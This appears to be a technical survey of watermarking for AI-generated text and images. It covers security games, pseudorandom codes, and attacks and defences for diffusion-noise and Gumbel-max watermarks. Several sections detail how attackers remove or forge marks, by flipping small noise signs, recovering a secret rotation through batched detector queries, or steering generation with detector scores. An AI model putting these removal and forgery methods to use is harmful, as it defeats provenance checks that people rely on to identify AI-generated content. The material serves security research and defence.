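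Lee and Chang define similar games for watermark removal. In the first, REM1, the attacker studies marked and unmarked samples, then receives a new marked sample and alters it within a distortion limit. In REM2, the attacker also sends the detector a batch of queries before receiving the new sample. In both games, a scheme is secure if the attacker succeeds no more often than random noise with a distortion limit larger by a fixed factor, apart from a difference that quickly vanishes as the key gets longer.

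| What the attacker gets | Encryption | Watermark removal |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | IND-CPA | REM1 |
| Also queries before the target arrives | IND-CCA1 | REM2, with batched queries |
| Also queries after the target arrives | IND-CCA2 | the ideal-code game, described below |

The toy watermark fails even the first game, because averaging 400 unrelated pictures marked with the same key would reveal about 98% of the signs without any queries. A scheme that passes REM1 can still fail REM2, as Lee and Chang showed with an image watermark.

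In the last encryption game, the attacker may not ask to have the target itself decrypted, since that would give them the message. Watermark games don't need this rule, because the attacker already knows that the detector will flag the unmodified target as watermarked.

### Marks in secret functions

Cryptographers first encountered this problem when they tried to watermark programs. Marking a program is pointless if anyone can rebuild it by observing its outputs, because an attacker can then write an unmarked copy. Researchers therefore focused on pseudorandom functions, which use a secret key to turn each input into a random-looking output. The owner marks a program that computes such a function, and a procedure called extraction later checks whether a suspect program carries the mark.

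In 2017 Sam Kim and David Wu built such a scheme on a standard assumption about lattices, but its security proof covered only attackers who couldn't use the extraction procedure. Quach, Wichs and Zirdelis write in *Watermarking PRFs under Standard Assumptions* that an attacker who can run that procedure on programs of their choice can break the scheme completely. They consider this a serious limitation, since extraction is meant to examine programs that an attacker may have written.

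In a simplified example, extraction runs the suspect program on one secret 128-bit input and checks for a particular output. The attacker takes a marked program, makes it give wrong outputs on half of all possible inputs, and submits it. If the detector no longer finds the mark, the secret input is in that half. The attacker repeats this, halving the remaining candidates each time, and finds the input in 128 queries. They can then remove the mark by changing the program's output at that input.

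Quach and colleagues published a repair in 2018. In the simplest version, each output consists of a pseudorandom value *f*(*x*) and a ciphertext containing a special input *z* and its value *f*(*z*). Only the watermarking authority can decrypt the ciphertext. To mark the program, the owner gives it a "punctured" key, which computes *f* correctly everywhere except at *z*. To extract the mark, the authority runs the suspect program on many random inputs, decrypts the ciphertexts to find *z* and *f*(*z*), and runs the program on *z*. If the result differs from *f*(*z*), the program is marked.

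To remove the mark while keeping the ciphertexts, an attacker would have to make the program output *f*(*z*) at *z*, and the punctured key doesn't let them calculate that value. They can use extraction queries to test guesses, but a guess at a 128-bit value has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right. The encryption is secure against attackers who can request decryptions, so the queries reveal nothing else. The mark survives even if the attacker alters almost all of the program's outputs, as long as a noticeable fraction stays the same.

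However, anyone who holds the authority's secret key can also break the pseudorandomness of every function in the family, including unmarked ones. *Public-Key Watermarking Schemes for Pseudorandom Functions* later described schemes in which neither marking nor extraction needs a secret key.

### Codes that look like coin tosses

This repair works because the attacker can't calculate one particular output. Text and pictures have no such output, since an attacker can write any word or set any pixel. Their watermarks have to survive a limited amount of damage while keeping their structure secret. Christ and Gunn (2024) invented pseudorandom codes for this purpose in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*. An error-correcting code gives strings of bits a structure that a receiver can recognise even after some bits have changed. In a pseudorandom code, only someone with the key can recognise the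 structure, and the codewords look like random bits to everyone else.

An AI model makes random choices as it writes, and the provider can base those choices on a new codeword for each text. Suppose the model writes bits instead of words, and the next bit should be 1 with probability 30%. If the codeword has a 0 at that position, the model writes 0. If the codeword has a 1, the model writes 1 with probability 60%. The written bit is then 1 exactly 30% of the time, as it should be, and it matches the codeword 80% of the time. It would always match if 0 and 1 were equally likely, and would match only half the time if just one value were possible.

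The secret key is a list of parity checks. Each check is a small set of positions at which every codeword has an even number of ones, apart from some noise that the encoder adds deliberately. The detector counts how many checks a string satisfies. An unrelated string satisfies about half of them. A damaged codeword satisfies more, because a check still holds if an even number of its bits are wrong. If a share *e* of the bits is wrong and each check has *t* positions, the chance that a check holds is:

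½ + ½(1 − 2*e*)^*t*

With 10,000 checks of ten positions each, the detector would typically count the following:

| Share of bits that are wrong | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 |
| 5% | 6,743 |
| 10% | 5,537 |
| 20% | 5,030 |
| Unrelated string | 5,000 |

The count for an unrelated string has a standard deviation of 50. A threshold of 5,250 therefore gives a false positive rate of about one in 3.5 million, and the detector still recognises codewords with 10% of their bits wrong. Recognising codewords with 20% of their bits wrong would require either hundreds of thousands of checks or shorter checks.

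Shorter checks tolerate more errors but are easier to find. An attacker with many marked texts can try every possible set of positions and see which sets have an even number of ones unusually often. A 1,000-bit codeword has about 166 million possible sets of three positions, which a computer can easily search, but about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. Christ and Gunn let the size of the checks grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length, which balances the two concerns. Short texts are a problem for this design because a 360-bit codeword has only 7.7 million possible sets of three positions.

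The codewords look random only if a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. The task is to find some secret bits from many equations, each giving the parity (odd or even) of the number of ones in a known subset of those bits. Ordinary algebra finds the secret if every equation is correct, but nobody knows a fast method when a fixed share of them is wrong. Christ and Gunn need LPN to stay hard even for an attacker who can take about 2^√*n* steps on a problem of size *n*. Alternatively, they can combine a weaker assumption about LPN with one about a less familiar problem, planted XOR. A reviewer pointed out that the original planted XOR assumption was false for their chosen parameters, which they then changed without losing any results.

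### How answers could reveal a parity check

A 12-bit code shows what a detector's answers might reveal. Suppose the secret checks are {1, 4, 9}, {2, 6, 11}, {3, 7, 10} and {5, 8, 12}, and the detector says yes if at least three of them hold. The codeword 101001101010 satisfies all four. The attacker flips bit 1, which breaks one check and leaves three, the minimum for a yes. The attacker then keeps bit 1 flipped and tries flipping each of the other bits, one at a time.

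| Bits flipped | Checks satisfied | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | yes |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | no |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | no |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | yes |
| 1 and 9 | 4 | yes |

Flipping a second bit from the same check makes the number of ones even again, so the answer is yes. Flipping a bit from another check breaks that check too, and the answer is no. After 11 queries, the attacker knows that bits 1, 4 and 9 belong together. If they know that every check has three bits, they can find all four checks with 24 queries. They can then forge the mark by flipping at most three bits of any string.

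In a full-sized code, each bit belongs to several checks and the encoder adds noise to the count, so finding which bits share a check would take many more queries. But two bits that share a check still affect the count differently from two that don't. An attacker who knows all the checks can fool the detector by changing a fraction of the codeword that approaches zero as the codeword gets longer.

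### Errors chosen after seeing other codewords

Christ and Gunn's error-tolerance proof assumes that the errors don't depend on the key or on earlier codewords, but real attackers can collect many marked texts before they edit one. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a deliberately flawed model, which normally marks its answers but gives an unmarked answer if the prompt contains the mark. An attacker who has never seen a marked text can't exploit this flaw, but one who can query the model can ask for a marked text, paste it in as the next prompt and get an unmarked text.

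Alrabiah and colleagues call a code adaptively robust if it withstands an attacker who chooses the errors after seeing earlier codewords. "Adaptively" does not refer to detector queries here, since this attacker has no access to the detector. They proved that a slightly modified version of Christ and Gunn's code is adaptively robust, as other researchers had conjectured. If the code only shows that a mark is present, it can tolerate errors in any share of the bits below one half. If it also carries a message, even a single bit, the limit is one quarter. The limit is lower because an attacker can take one codeword for 0 and one for 1, which differ in about half their positions, and build a string that differs from each in about a quarter. No decoder can read that string as both 0 and 1.

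The proof depends on the attacker not knowing which checks the detector uses. Even an attacker who can create codewords knows only that these checks are a random sample from an enormous number of possible ones. Alrabiah and colleagues show that any sufficiently small set of errors leaves clearly more than half of the possible checks satisfied, so a random sample will almost certainly detect the codeword. The argument fails if the attacker learns which checks are in the sample, and detector answers like those in the 12-bit example can reveal this.

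### A detector whose answers the attacker can predict

Alrabiah and colleagues first describe an ideal system, with no key, to account for detector queries. Each time someone requests a codeword for a message, the system returns a new random string and records it with the message. When someone submits a string, the system checks whether it differs from any recorded codeword in at most a fraction *δ* of its bits. If so, the system returns that codeword's message. Otherwise it reports that there is no mark.

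A real code is ideal if no efficient attacker can tell it apart from this system, even by requesting codewords and submitting strings in any order. An attacker who keeps a copy of every codeword can work out the ideal system's answers without querying it. If the real detector gives the same answers, those answers can't reveal anything about its key.

An ordinary pseudorandom code doesn't meet this standard because it sometimes recognises strings that are more than *δ* away, and which ones it recognises depends on the key. Alrabiah and colleagues fix this by adding a few steps to any adaptively robust code. To encode a message, the program:

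1. picks a random string *r*;
2. applies a secret pseudorandom function to *r* and the message, which gives two more strings, *R*₁ and *R*₂;
3. encodes *r*, the message and *R*₂ together, using *R*₁ for all the random choices in the encoding.

The detector decodes what it receives and recalculates *R*₁ and *R*₂. If *R*₂ doesn't match, it rejects the input, which stops attackers from inventing valid codewords. If *R*₂ matches, the detector can rebuild the original codeword exactly. It then counts the bits that differ from the submitted string and accepts only if their share is at most *δ*.

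If the 12-bit code had a detector like this, which accepted at most one wrong bit, it would reject the codeword with bits 1 and 2 flipped and also with bits 1 and 4 flipped, because each string has two wrong bits. The attacker could predict both answers by counting the flips, so the answers would no longer show which bits share a check.

The security proof uses this predictability to replace the real detector's answers with ideal ones, one query at a time. At each step, the attacker could have calculated all the earlier answers from the codewords they received, so those answers gave them no advantage. The proof can therefore rely on adaptive robustness, even though that property covers only attackers without access to the detector.

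The attacker in this proof sees the codewords, but a chatbot user sees only text that partly agrees with a codeword, so the user can't always predict the detector's answer for an edited text near the limit. By bringing a text to the limit and changing one bit at a time, the user could work out its codeword, much as in the sensitivity attack. This doesn't endanger the key, because the proof already allows the attacker to have every codeword, but it would help the user remove the mark from that text with as few changes as possible. The detector can also give unpredictable answers about other people's texts, but those answers reveal only whether the text is close to a codeword the provider has issued.

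Alrabiah and colleagues prove that ideal codes exist for any *δ* below one quarter if LPN is as hard as Christ and Gunn assume. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) still gives this assumption as the basis for pseudorandom codes. Alrabiah and colleagues' second version also lets the attacker have the key for creating codewords. It tolerates errors in at most 1/32 of the bits, and its proof treats a hash function as if it were perfectly random.

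These results hold for any number of queries that an efficient attacker could make, so the provider doesn't need a query limit to protect the key. But they describe what happens as codewords grow longer and don't give the length needed in practice. For every known pseudorandom code, there are attacks much faster than trying every key, so codewords must be long.

### Edits that the guarantee does not cover

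By definition, an attacker can remove the mark from an ideal code by changing more than a share *δ* of the bits. In practice fewer changes are enough, because the generated text already differs from its codeword. In the earlier example, where the model writes 1 with a probability of 30%, the written bits disagree with the codeword 20% of the time. If the limit is just under 25%, the attacker needs to change only about another 5% of the bits. If the more likely bit has a probability above 75% on average, the text is over the limit before anyone edits it.

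A code that only shows whether a mark is present tolerates more errors when the attacker has no detector, but nobody has built an ideal version with an error limit of one quarter or more. Alrabiah and colleagues write that building one appears to need new ideas.

Their proofs also cover only substitutions, which change bits without moving the others. If someone deletes a word near the start of a text, all the later bits move up by one position, and about half of them no longer match the codeword. An attacker can exploit this by asking a chatbot to insert emojis at random places in its answer, then deleting them.

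Christ and Gunn partly solve this by replacing each bit of the codeword with a block of random bits in which that bit's value is the majority. A random block of 100 bits typically has about ten more of one value than of the other, so losing a few bits rarely changes the majority. The blocks still look random because the codeword does. This version survives deletions and substitutions at random places if the text is varied enough. The proof does not cover an attacker who uses the detector's answers to decide which words to delete.

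Paraphrasing changes the words, their order and their number at once. The definition in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) allows the symbols of a code to come from any vocabulary and the errors to come from any specified process. But a designer would still have to specify what paraphrasing does to a text and build a code that survives it.

Pictures suit these codes better because the provider can hide the codeword in an image generator's latent representation, a fixed-length list of numbers that the generator turns into the picture. Editing the picture changes those numbers but doesn't shift their positions. An attacker may still be able to change many of the codeword's bits by adjusting the numbers slightly, which is why Lee and Chang distinguish a mark that nobody can detect without the key from one that nobody can remove.

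### Erasing a mark without a detector

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that a determined attacker can always get past these limits. They call a watermark strong if no efficient attacker can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the content, and weak if it resists only a specified set of changes. They prove that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible even if the attacker has neither the key nor access to a detector.

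The attacker needs a way to judge quality and a way to make small random changes. For an essay, they might replace a few words, check whether the result is still as good an answer to the prompt, and keep the change if it is. They repeat this many times. The meaning can drift, because a cheating student only needs an essay that would get the same grade.

This process is a random walk through all the good answers to the prompt. If the walk is long enough, its endpoint no longer depends on its starting point, and so doesn't depend on the watermark key either. The detector will then flag the final text no more often than it flags text unrelated to the key. With a false positive rate of one in a thousand, the attacker succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, apart from a small error because the walk is finite.

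The first assumption is that the attacker can judge quality accurately. Zhang and colleagues think this is realistic because checking an answer is usually easier than writing one, and the attacker could even use the watermarked model itself as the judge. The second assumption is that small changes preserve quality often enough, and that the walk can reach the other good answers and stop depending on its starting point reasonably quickly. The second assumption fails if a prompt has only one correct answer, but then the provider can't watermark the answer either, because the model has no alternatives to choose from.

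The attack was tested on three text watermarks, using a small model to replace short stretches of text. Average detection scores were 3.5 to 8.2 standard deviations above chance before the attack and 0.7 to 1.6 after it, below the usual threshold for a 5% false positive rate. Where the attack succeeded, GPT-4 rated the edited texts only slightly worse than the originals, with averages between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

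The theorem doesn't contradict the results on ideal codes. An ideal code is a weak watermark by Zhang and colleagues' definition, because it protects only against changes within a fixed distance, and they explicitly leave open whether weak watermarks can resist attack. The theorem also gives a provider no reason to restrict its detector, since the walk doesn't use one.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions. To find out whether the walk loses all trace of its starting point, they took two answers to the same prompt, edited one with up to 1,000 word replacements or 100 rewrites of the whole text, and asked a language model which answer the result came from. Llama 3.1 identified the right origin in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models identified it in the remaining 53. The combined score of 100% is somewhat inflated because the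 stronger models saw only the failures, but Llama 3.1's score alone is far above chance.

This shows that the walks were too short for the theorem to apply. The watermarks may still have been removed, because a text can lose the statistical pattern in its wording and keep the subject and outline of the original.

They measured removal separately, on three watermarks designed for text. The attacks removed the mark 26% of the time. When people checked whether the edited texts were still as good as the originals, the success rate fell to 10.5%, partly because the automatic judges were unreliable. The best judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, scored 77% against human judgments on a measure that combines missed and false detections of preserved quality. Zhang and colleagues expected their assumptions to become more realistic as models improve, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

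An attacker may not need a long walk, since a single rephrasing was usually enough in Milis and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different watermarks and quality standards, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that the theorem is interesting only if the attacker's own model is much weaker than the watermarked one, since someone with an equally good unmarked model could ignore the marked text and generate a new answer.

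## A hidden decision boundary recovered by batched queries, and its repair

A diffusion model's starting noise is a natural place to hide a pseudorandom codeword. This noise is a list of random numbers, which a model such as Stable Diffusion turns into a picture by removing noise in many small steps. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, which makes 512 by 512 pixel pictures, the list has *d* = 16,384 numbers. Each comes from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so it is as likely to be negative as positive.

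Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, choose the signs of these numbers and draw their sizes at random. For each picture, the provider generates a new codeword and sets the signs to match its bits. Without the key, the codeword looks random, as do the signs of ordinary starting noise, so no efficient test can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, even by comparing thousands of them. When Gunn and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 pictures of each kind, it did no better than chance on new pictures, although it learned to recognise every other watermark they tried. Their settings were weaker than the proof requires, and they advise against relying on the scheme where undetectability is critical.

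To check a picture, the detector runs the model backwards to estimate the starting noise, usually without knowing the prompt, and reads the sign of each number in it. Because the estimate is approximate, numbers close to zero can easily come back with the wrong sign, so the detector gives more weight to those further from zero.

### Flipping the smallest numbers

Numbers close to zero are also useful to an attacker. Changing 0.03 to −0.03 moves the number by only 0.06 but makes one bit of the codeword wrong. *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses this. The attacker estimates the starting noise as the detector does, flips the signs of the numbers closest to zero and generates the picture again.

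The cost of an attack is the distance it moves the list, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The whole list has a length of about 128. Flipping the smallest 5% of the numbers moves it by about 2. Random noise with standard deviation *σ* flips this share of the signs:

arctan(*σ*) / π

Flipping 5% requires a *σ* of 0.158, which moves the list by about 20. Random noise is wasteful because it also changes numbers too large to flip and pushes half of the small ones away from zero. Lee and colleagues report a saving of up to 15 times, but their table of flipped bits supports a factor of about ten here.

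An attacker could make smaller changes by moving each number only just past zero, but that leaves too many numbers near zero, and the model then produces visibly worse pictures. Exact flips avoid this because the list still looks like ordinary noise.

In a test on 100 pictures, with a distance limit of 12 and no knowledge of the prompts, flipping removed the mark from 43% of them, while random noise removed it from 14%. When the attacker used the exact starting noise instead of an estimate, flipping removed the mark from only 17%. Lee and colleagues explain that the attacker's estimate contains much the same errors as the detector's, so it predicts the detector's reading better than the exact noise does. The attack often fails, but it shows that an undetectable mark can be easier to remove than tests with random noise suggest.

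### Hiding the signs behind a rotation

The attack works because each bit of the codeword depends on one visible number. Lee and colleagues defend against it by rotating the starting noise before the model uses it. The provider chooses a secret random rotation *A* once, applies it to every marked list, and undoes it before reading the signs. Rotated bell-curve noise is still bell-curve noise, so the pictures are just as good.

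For example, suppose the codeword requires two plus signs and the provider draws (0.1, 1.5). Without a rotation, the attacker can flip a bit by changing 0.1 to −0.1, which moves the point by 0.2. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives (−0.99, 1.13), in which neither number is small. If the attacker flips the sign of −0.99, the number with the smaller magnitude, the detector rotates the result back to (1.5, 0.1). The attacker has moved the point by 1.98 without changing either hidden sign. Someone who knew the rotation could lower both visible numbers by 0.14, moving the point by only 0.2, and the detector would recover (−0.1, 1.5).

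Lee and colleagues proved that an efficient attacker with marked examples but no access to the detector cannot do noticeably better than random noise of the same size. The attacker learns nothing about the rotation from the examples, so any change they choose is independent of it. When the detector undoes the rotation, that change points in a random direction, as noise does.

The proof requires a "well-behaved" detector, one that accepts every list whose signs are close enough to the codeword. Otherwise the detector could contain a back door. Lee and colleagues give the example of a detector that rejects any list to which someone has added a faint copy of two other marked lists, which an attacker could do without knowing the rotation.

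The rotation is a 16,384 by 16,384 table of numbers that takes up about 1.07 gigabytes and adds 1.1 seconds per picture. Lee and colleagues suspected that a detector's answers about noisy copies could reveal the rotation, but they left the question open.

### What the escaping copies have in common

In October 2026, Lee and Chang published an attack that recovers the rotation from such answers. The attacker adds different random noise to many copies of one marked list and submits them together. The noise is strong enough to bring the copies near the detector's limit, where the attacker can't predict the answers.

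The added noise is equally likely to point in any direction. But a copy escapes detection only if the noise flips more hidden signs than the detector tolerates, and the noise flips a hidden sign only when it pushes far enough along one of the hidden axes. The copies that escape therefore vary more along those axes than in other directions. In the two-number example, noise that flips the first hidden sign mostly points down and to the left, along a diagonal that can't be inferred from the visible numbers.

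Independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals, can find these directions by searching for those in which the data least resemble a bell curve. The attacker can then undo the rotation and flip the smallest numbers again. The provider uses the same rotation for every picture, so the attacker only has to find it once. A single batch of queries is enough because the attacker chooses the noise at random, without needing earlier answers.

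Thousands of signs count towards the detector's limit, so each one only slightly affects which copies escape detection. Lee and Chang conclude that the attacker needs at least about *d*² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For *d* = 16,384, that is about 270 million queries.

They base this on a theorem by Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, but overstate it by calling the limit information-theoretic. The theorem covers only a broad class of fast algorithms, and Auddy and Yuan also show that with unlimited computing power, a number of samples proportional to *d* is enough for their problem. The theorem also doesn't establish 270 million as a minimum, because it divides *d*² by the tenth power of the logarithm of *d*, which is about 7 billion at this size.

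Counting bits gives better support for the *d*² estimate. A rotation in 16,384 dimensions has about 134 million independent angles, and each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Whatever method an attacker uses, they therefore need on the order of 100 million answers to find all the angles even roughly. Auddy and Yuan's smaller number is consistent with this, because each of their samples is a list of numbers and can carry far more than one bit.

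### How much of the rotation the experiments recovered

Lee and Chang tested the attack with a budget of *d*² queries. They measured the average cosine similarity between the recovered axes and the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Random guessing would score about 0.008 at the largest size.

| Dimensions | Detector tolerates 1% wrong signs | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
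| 8,192 | 0.999 | 0.930 | 0.899 |
| 16,384 | 0.987 | 0.915 | 0.871 |

Every recovered axis had a similarity above 0.85, a common threshold for a good match. The largest case, with the dimensions of Stable Diffusion 2.1, took about 23 hours on five GPUs.

Some of these results are better than the stated number of queries allows. With 4,096 dimensions, *d*² answers provide at most two bits for each angle of the rotation, but a similarity of 0.999 requires four to five. The simulation must have used more information than those answers provide. This could have happened if *d*² counts only the copies that escaped, for example. The two lower scores at the largest size are within the limit.

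The attacker in this experiment also probably submitted lists of starting noise directly instead of pictures, since Lee and Chang describe generating pictures and running the model backwards only for later tests. An attacker querying a public service would have to make a picture for every query. At 2.5 seconds each, 268 million pictures would take one graphics processor 21 years, or a thousand processors eight days, even with no limit on queries per account.

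Lee and Chang measured how well they recovered the rotation, but not how often an attacker could then remove the mark. A rougher estimate might be enough for removal, as it was with the toy signs, and would take fewer queries.

### A fresh rotation for every picture

Changing the rotation for every picture would prevent an attacker from reusing it, but the detector has to know which rotation to undo. Lee and Chang borrowed a solution from encryption, where two parties often use a long-term key only to exchange a one-time key, which then protects the message. To mark a picture, the provider:

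1. picks a one-time random number *r*;
2. gives the first half of the starting noise the signs of a pseudorandom codeword that encodes *r*;
3. gives the second half signs that a secret pseudorandom function computes from *r*;
4. generates a new rotation *B* from *r* and applies it to the second half;
5. applies the long-term rotation *A* to the whole list.

The detector undoes *A* and decodes *r* from the first half. It then regenerates *B*, undoes it, and compares the signs of the second half with those it computes from *r*. It returns yes if few enough signs differ.

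The detector can return "no" because it can't decode *r* or because too many signs in the second half are wrong. If decoding failures were common, the results would reveal the long-term rotation. Lee and Chang prevent this by making the first half tolerate more errors. An attacker who doesn't know the rotations can't target particular signs, so random noise causes about the same share of errors in both halves, and the second half fails first. The results then depend almost entirely on *B*, which the provider doesn't use for any other picture.

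If *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ are the shares of errors that the first and second halves can tolerate, the proof requires:

*τ*₁ − *τ*₂ > √(ln *d* × ln ln *d* / *d*)

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the right-hand side is 3.7 percentage points. Lee and Chang measured tolerances of 31% and 26% when the mark carried a message, a gap of five points. The error rates of the two halves would rarely differ by more than two points by chance alone. When they ran their recovery attack on the new scheme, the average similarity was at most 0.01.

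### Why the attacker gains a factor of root two

In Lee and Chang's removal games, which compare an attacker with random noise, security with constant *c* means that every efficient attacker satisfies the following for every distance limit *ε*:

Pr(attack within *ε* succeeds) ≤ Pr(random noise of size *cε* succeeds) + a negligible amount

The two rotation schemes fare differently in REM1, REM2 and a third, adaptive game, REM3.

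| Game | What the attacker gets | Single secret rotation (2025) | Long-term and one-time rotations (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM1 | marked and unmarked examples | secure, *c* = 1 | secure, *c* = √2 |
| REM2 | also one batch of queries, before the target arrives | broken with about *d*² queries | secure, *c* = √2 |
| REM3 | also adaptive queries | broken | no guarantee |

The theorem for REM2 assumes that the codes, the pseudorandom function and the generated rotations all look random to an efficient attacker. It also requires the gap between the two tolerances.

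The factor √2 comes from dividing the list in half. The one-time rotation mixes numbers only within the second half, and the long-term rotation always sends that half to the same set of directions. An attacker could learn that set without learning the axes that carry the individual signs, and then put their whole change into the second half instead of wasting some of it on the first.

For example, an attacker with a limit of 10 can change the second half by 10. Random noise spreads evenly over both halves, so it needs a total size of 10 × √2, or about 14.1, to change each by 10. Within the second half, the attacker's change still works like random noise, because *B* hides the axes. Lee and Chang call the constant tight because an attacker who knows the two halves can achieve this saving, so a smaller constant would be wrong for this design. Their proof assumes the attacker already knows the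 halves.

This advantage is small compared with the roughly tenfold saving from flipping the smallest numbers in the unprotected scheme. If the detector recovered the starting noise perfectly, flipping 26% of the signs would take random noise of length 136, or a change of length 96 concentrated in one half. The starting noise has a length of 128, so either change would replace much of it.

### From starting noise to actual pictures

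The extra rotation does not seem to harm the pictures. Lee and Chang generated 10,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and calculated their Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two collections of pictures and is lower when they are more alike. The average was 63.80 with the rotation, compared with 63.46 for unmarked pictures and 63.74 for Gunn and colleagues' watermark. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated measurements. A separate score for how well the pictures matched their prompts also barely changed.

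Marking a picture took 0.1 seconds and reading the mark 0.2 seconds, not counting the time to generate the picture or run the model backwards. For Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model with 65,536 starting numbers, these steps took 1.2 and 1.9 seconds. The two rotations took up about 20 gigabytes of memory for that model, compared with 1.3 for the smaller one.

The mark also survived most ordinary processing. On 100 pictures from the smaller model, the detector found it in 99% after JPEG compression at quality 75 and in 93% at quality 50. When the mark carried a 512-bit message, the detector recovered the message from 95% and 91% of pictures, respectively. The mark survived an attack that adds noise to a picture's internal representation and lets a diffusion model rebuild it.

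Lee and Chang then flipped the smallest numbers in the starting noise, as in the 2025 attack. With a distance limit of 30, this removed the simple mark from 8% of pictures, the same rate as random noise. It removed marks with a message from 19% of pictures, compared with 17% for random noise. They did not test an attacker who puts the whole change into one half, the case that produces the theorem's factor of √2.

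Even the results for random noise show how much the imperfect backward run matters. Noise of size 30 should flip only about 7% of the signs, far below the 26% that the scheme tolerated. Errors in estimating the starting noise had probably already used up much of that tolerance. Lee and Chang argue that these errors don't invalidate the theorem, because the backward run doesn't depend on the secret rotations, so its errors act like random noise. This protects the secrecy of the rotations, but the errors still leave the detector less able to tolerate an attacker's changes.

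An attacker can also try to increase those errors. The theorem measures the distance between lists of starting noise, but people judge a removal by looking at the picture. A barely visible change to the pixels may produce a very different estimate of that noise. Gunn and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the network that converts the picture into the model's internal representation and chooses pixel changes to mislead it. They considered the attack powerful and suggested keeping that network private. Lee and Chang exclude such attacks from their proof.

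In 2024, Gunn and colleagues found that existing attacks couldn't remove their mark without significantly degrading the pictures. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that widely available models can now remove it and keep the pictures usable. *MarkCleaner* (2026) uses tiny geometric changes to disturb watermarks in the starting noise, without access to a detector. Both papers appeared before Lee and Chang's repair, which hides the axes and is not designed to stop either method.

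### Adaptive queries and a second batch

A real attacker, unlike the one in REM2, usually has the target picture before querying the detector and can submit altered versions of it. The attacker might learn enough about that picture's one-time rotation to remove its mark, even if the answers reveal nothing about other pictures. The theorem does not cover this attack, or attacks that search for a nearby unmarked version one query at a time.

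Lee and Chang think an adaptive attacker could probably recover the long-term rotation too. The attacker would first learn the one-time part for one picture, then make only changes that don't affect that half. The detector's answers would then depend on whether it could still decode *r*, which would expose the long-term rotation. They expect this to take on the order of *d*² queries again. Each half has 8,192 dimensions, so *d*² is about 67 million.

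They suggest that per-account limits, slower answers and monitoring for related queries would make this difficult. But the attack they outline needs little adaptivity. Each of its two stages could be one large batch, so the attacker would wait only once between them and could still spread nearly all the queries over many accounts. Lee and Chang think that a scheme secure against adaptive queries probably couldn't use the long-term rotation, and the detector would then need another way to find each picture's one-time number.

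## A text watermark with one public key and one private key

Those proofs do not cover the statistical methods that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use to mark their models' text, or the one used in the watermark Meta has released. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much a public detector would help an attacker. Milis and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Gumbel-max, a watermark that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022.

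A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives every candidate token a probability *p* and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. With the Gumbel-max watermark, the program instead uses the key and the last few tokens (three in most of these experiments) to give each candidate a secret number *r* between 0 and 1, then picks the candidate with the highest *r*^(1/*p*).

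| Candidate | Probability *p* | Secret number *r* | *r*^(1/*p*) | Score if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| table | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 2.30 |
| shelf | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.20 |

The model writes "table", although "stove" was more likely. With a different key or different preceding words, it might have chosen another candidate. Over all possible keys, it chooses "table" exactly 30% of the time, so the watermark doesn't favour any word.

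The detector recomputes *r* for each token in the text, which it can do without the model, and adds up the scores:

*S* = sum of −ln(1 − *r*)

In unmarked text, a token scores 1 on average, so a hundred tokens total about 100. The total exceeds 134 only about once in a thousand times. Marked tokens score more because the rule tends to select tokens with high values of *r*. The average is 1.5 if the model was choosing between two equally likely tokens, and 2.9 if it was choosing among ten. If only one token was possible, the average stays at 1. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that predictable text therefore contains little evidence of the mark.

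Replacing a token also changes the secret numbers of the next three, so one edit can erase the evidence from four tokens. Even so, if an attacker replaces 10% of the tokens at random, about two thirds of the evidence survives.

### Attacks on a detector that returns scores

*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studied attackers who could query a detector that returned its score. Its main example was a green-list watermark, which uses the key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The model then chooses green words more often, and the detector counts them.

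To get unmarked text from the marked model, the attacker looked at the five most likely next tokens at each step, queried the detector on possible continuations and favoured those with low scores. This took 2.4 queries per token, and every text escaped detection. To forge the mark, the attacker generated text with their own small model and favoured continuations with high scores. This worked 98% of the time and took about three queries per token, or 600 for a 200-token text. Results for two other watermarks were similar, with removal working 96% of the time on both, and forgery working 98% of the time on one and 85% on the other.

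Pang and colleagues then added random noise to the scores, in an amount meant to hide the effect of changing a single token. The idea comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group without revealing any one person's data. The noise depends on the submitted content, as in the Philips patent by Linnartz, Maes and colleagues, but also on a secret key, so repeating a query doesn't help an attacker. Forgery success fell from 98% to 0%, while the detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%.

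The 0% applies to an attacker who doesn't adapt to the noise. Pang and colleagues note that an attacker could replace several tokens at once to move the score further, although this would take many more queries. As with images, an attacker could also average over slightly different versions of the text. The defence is weaker against removal, because an attacker who learns nothing from the scores chooses almost at random among likely words, and that alone often removes the mark.

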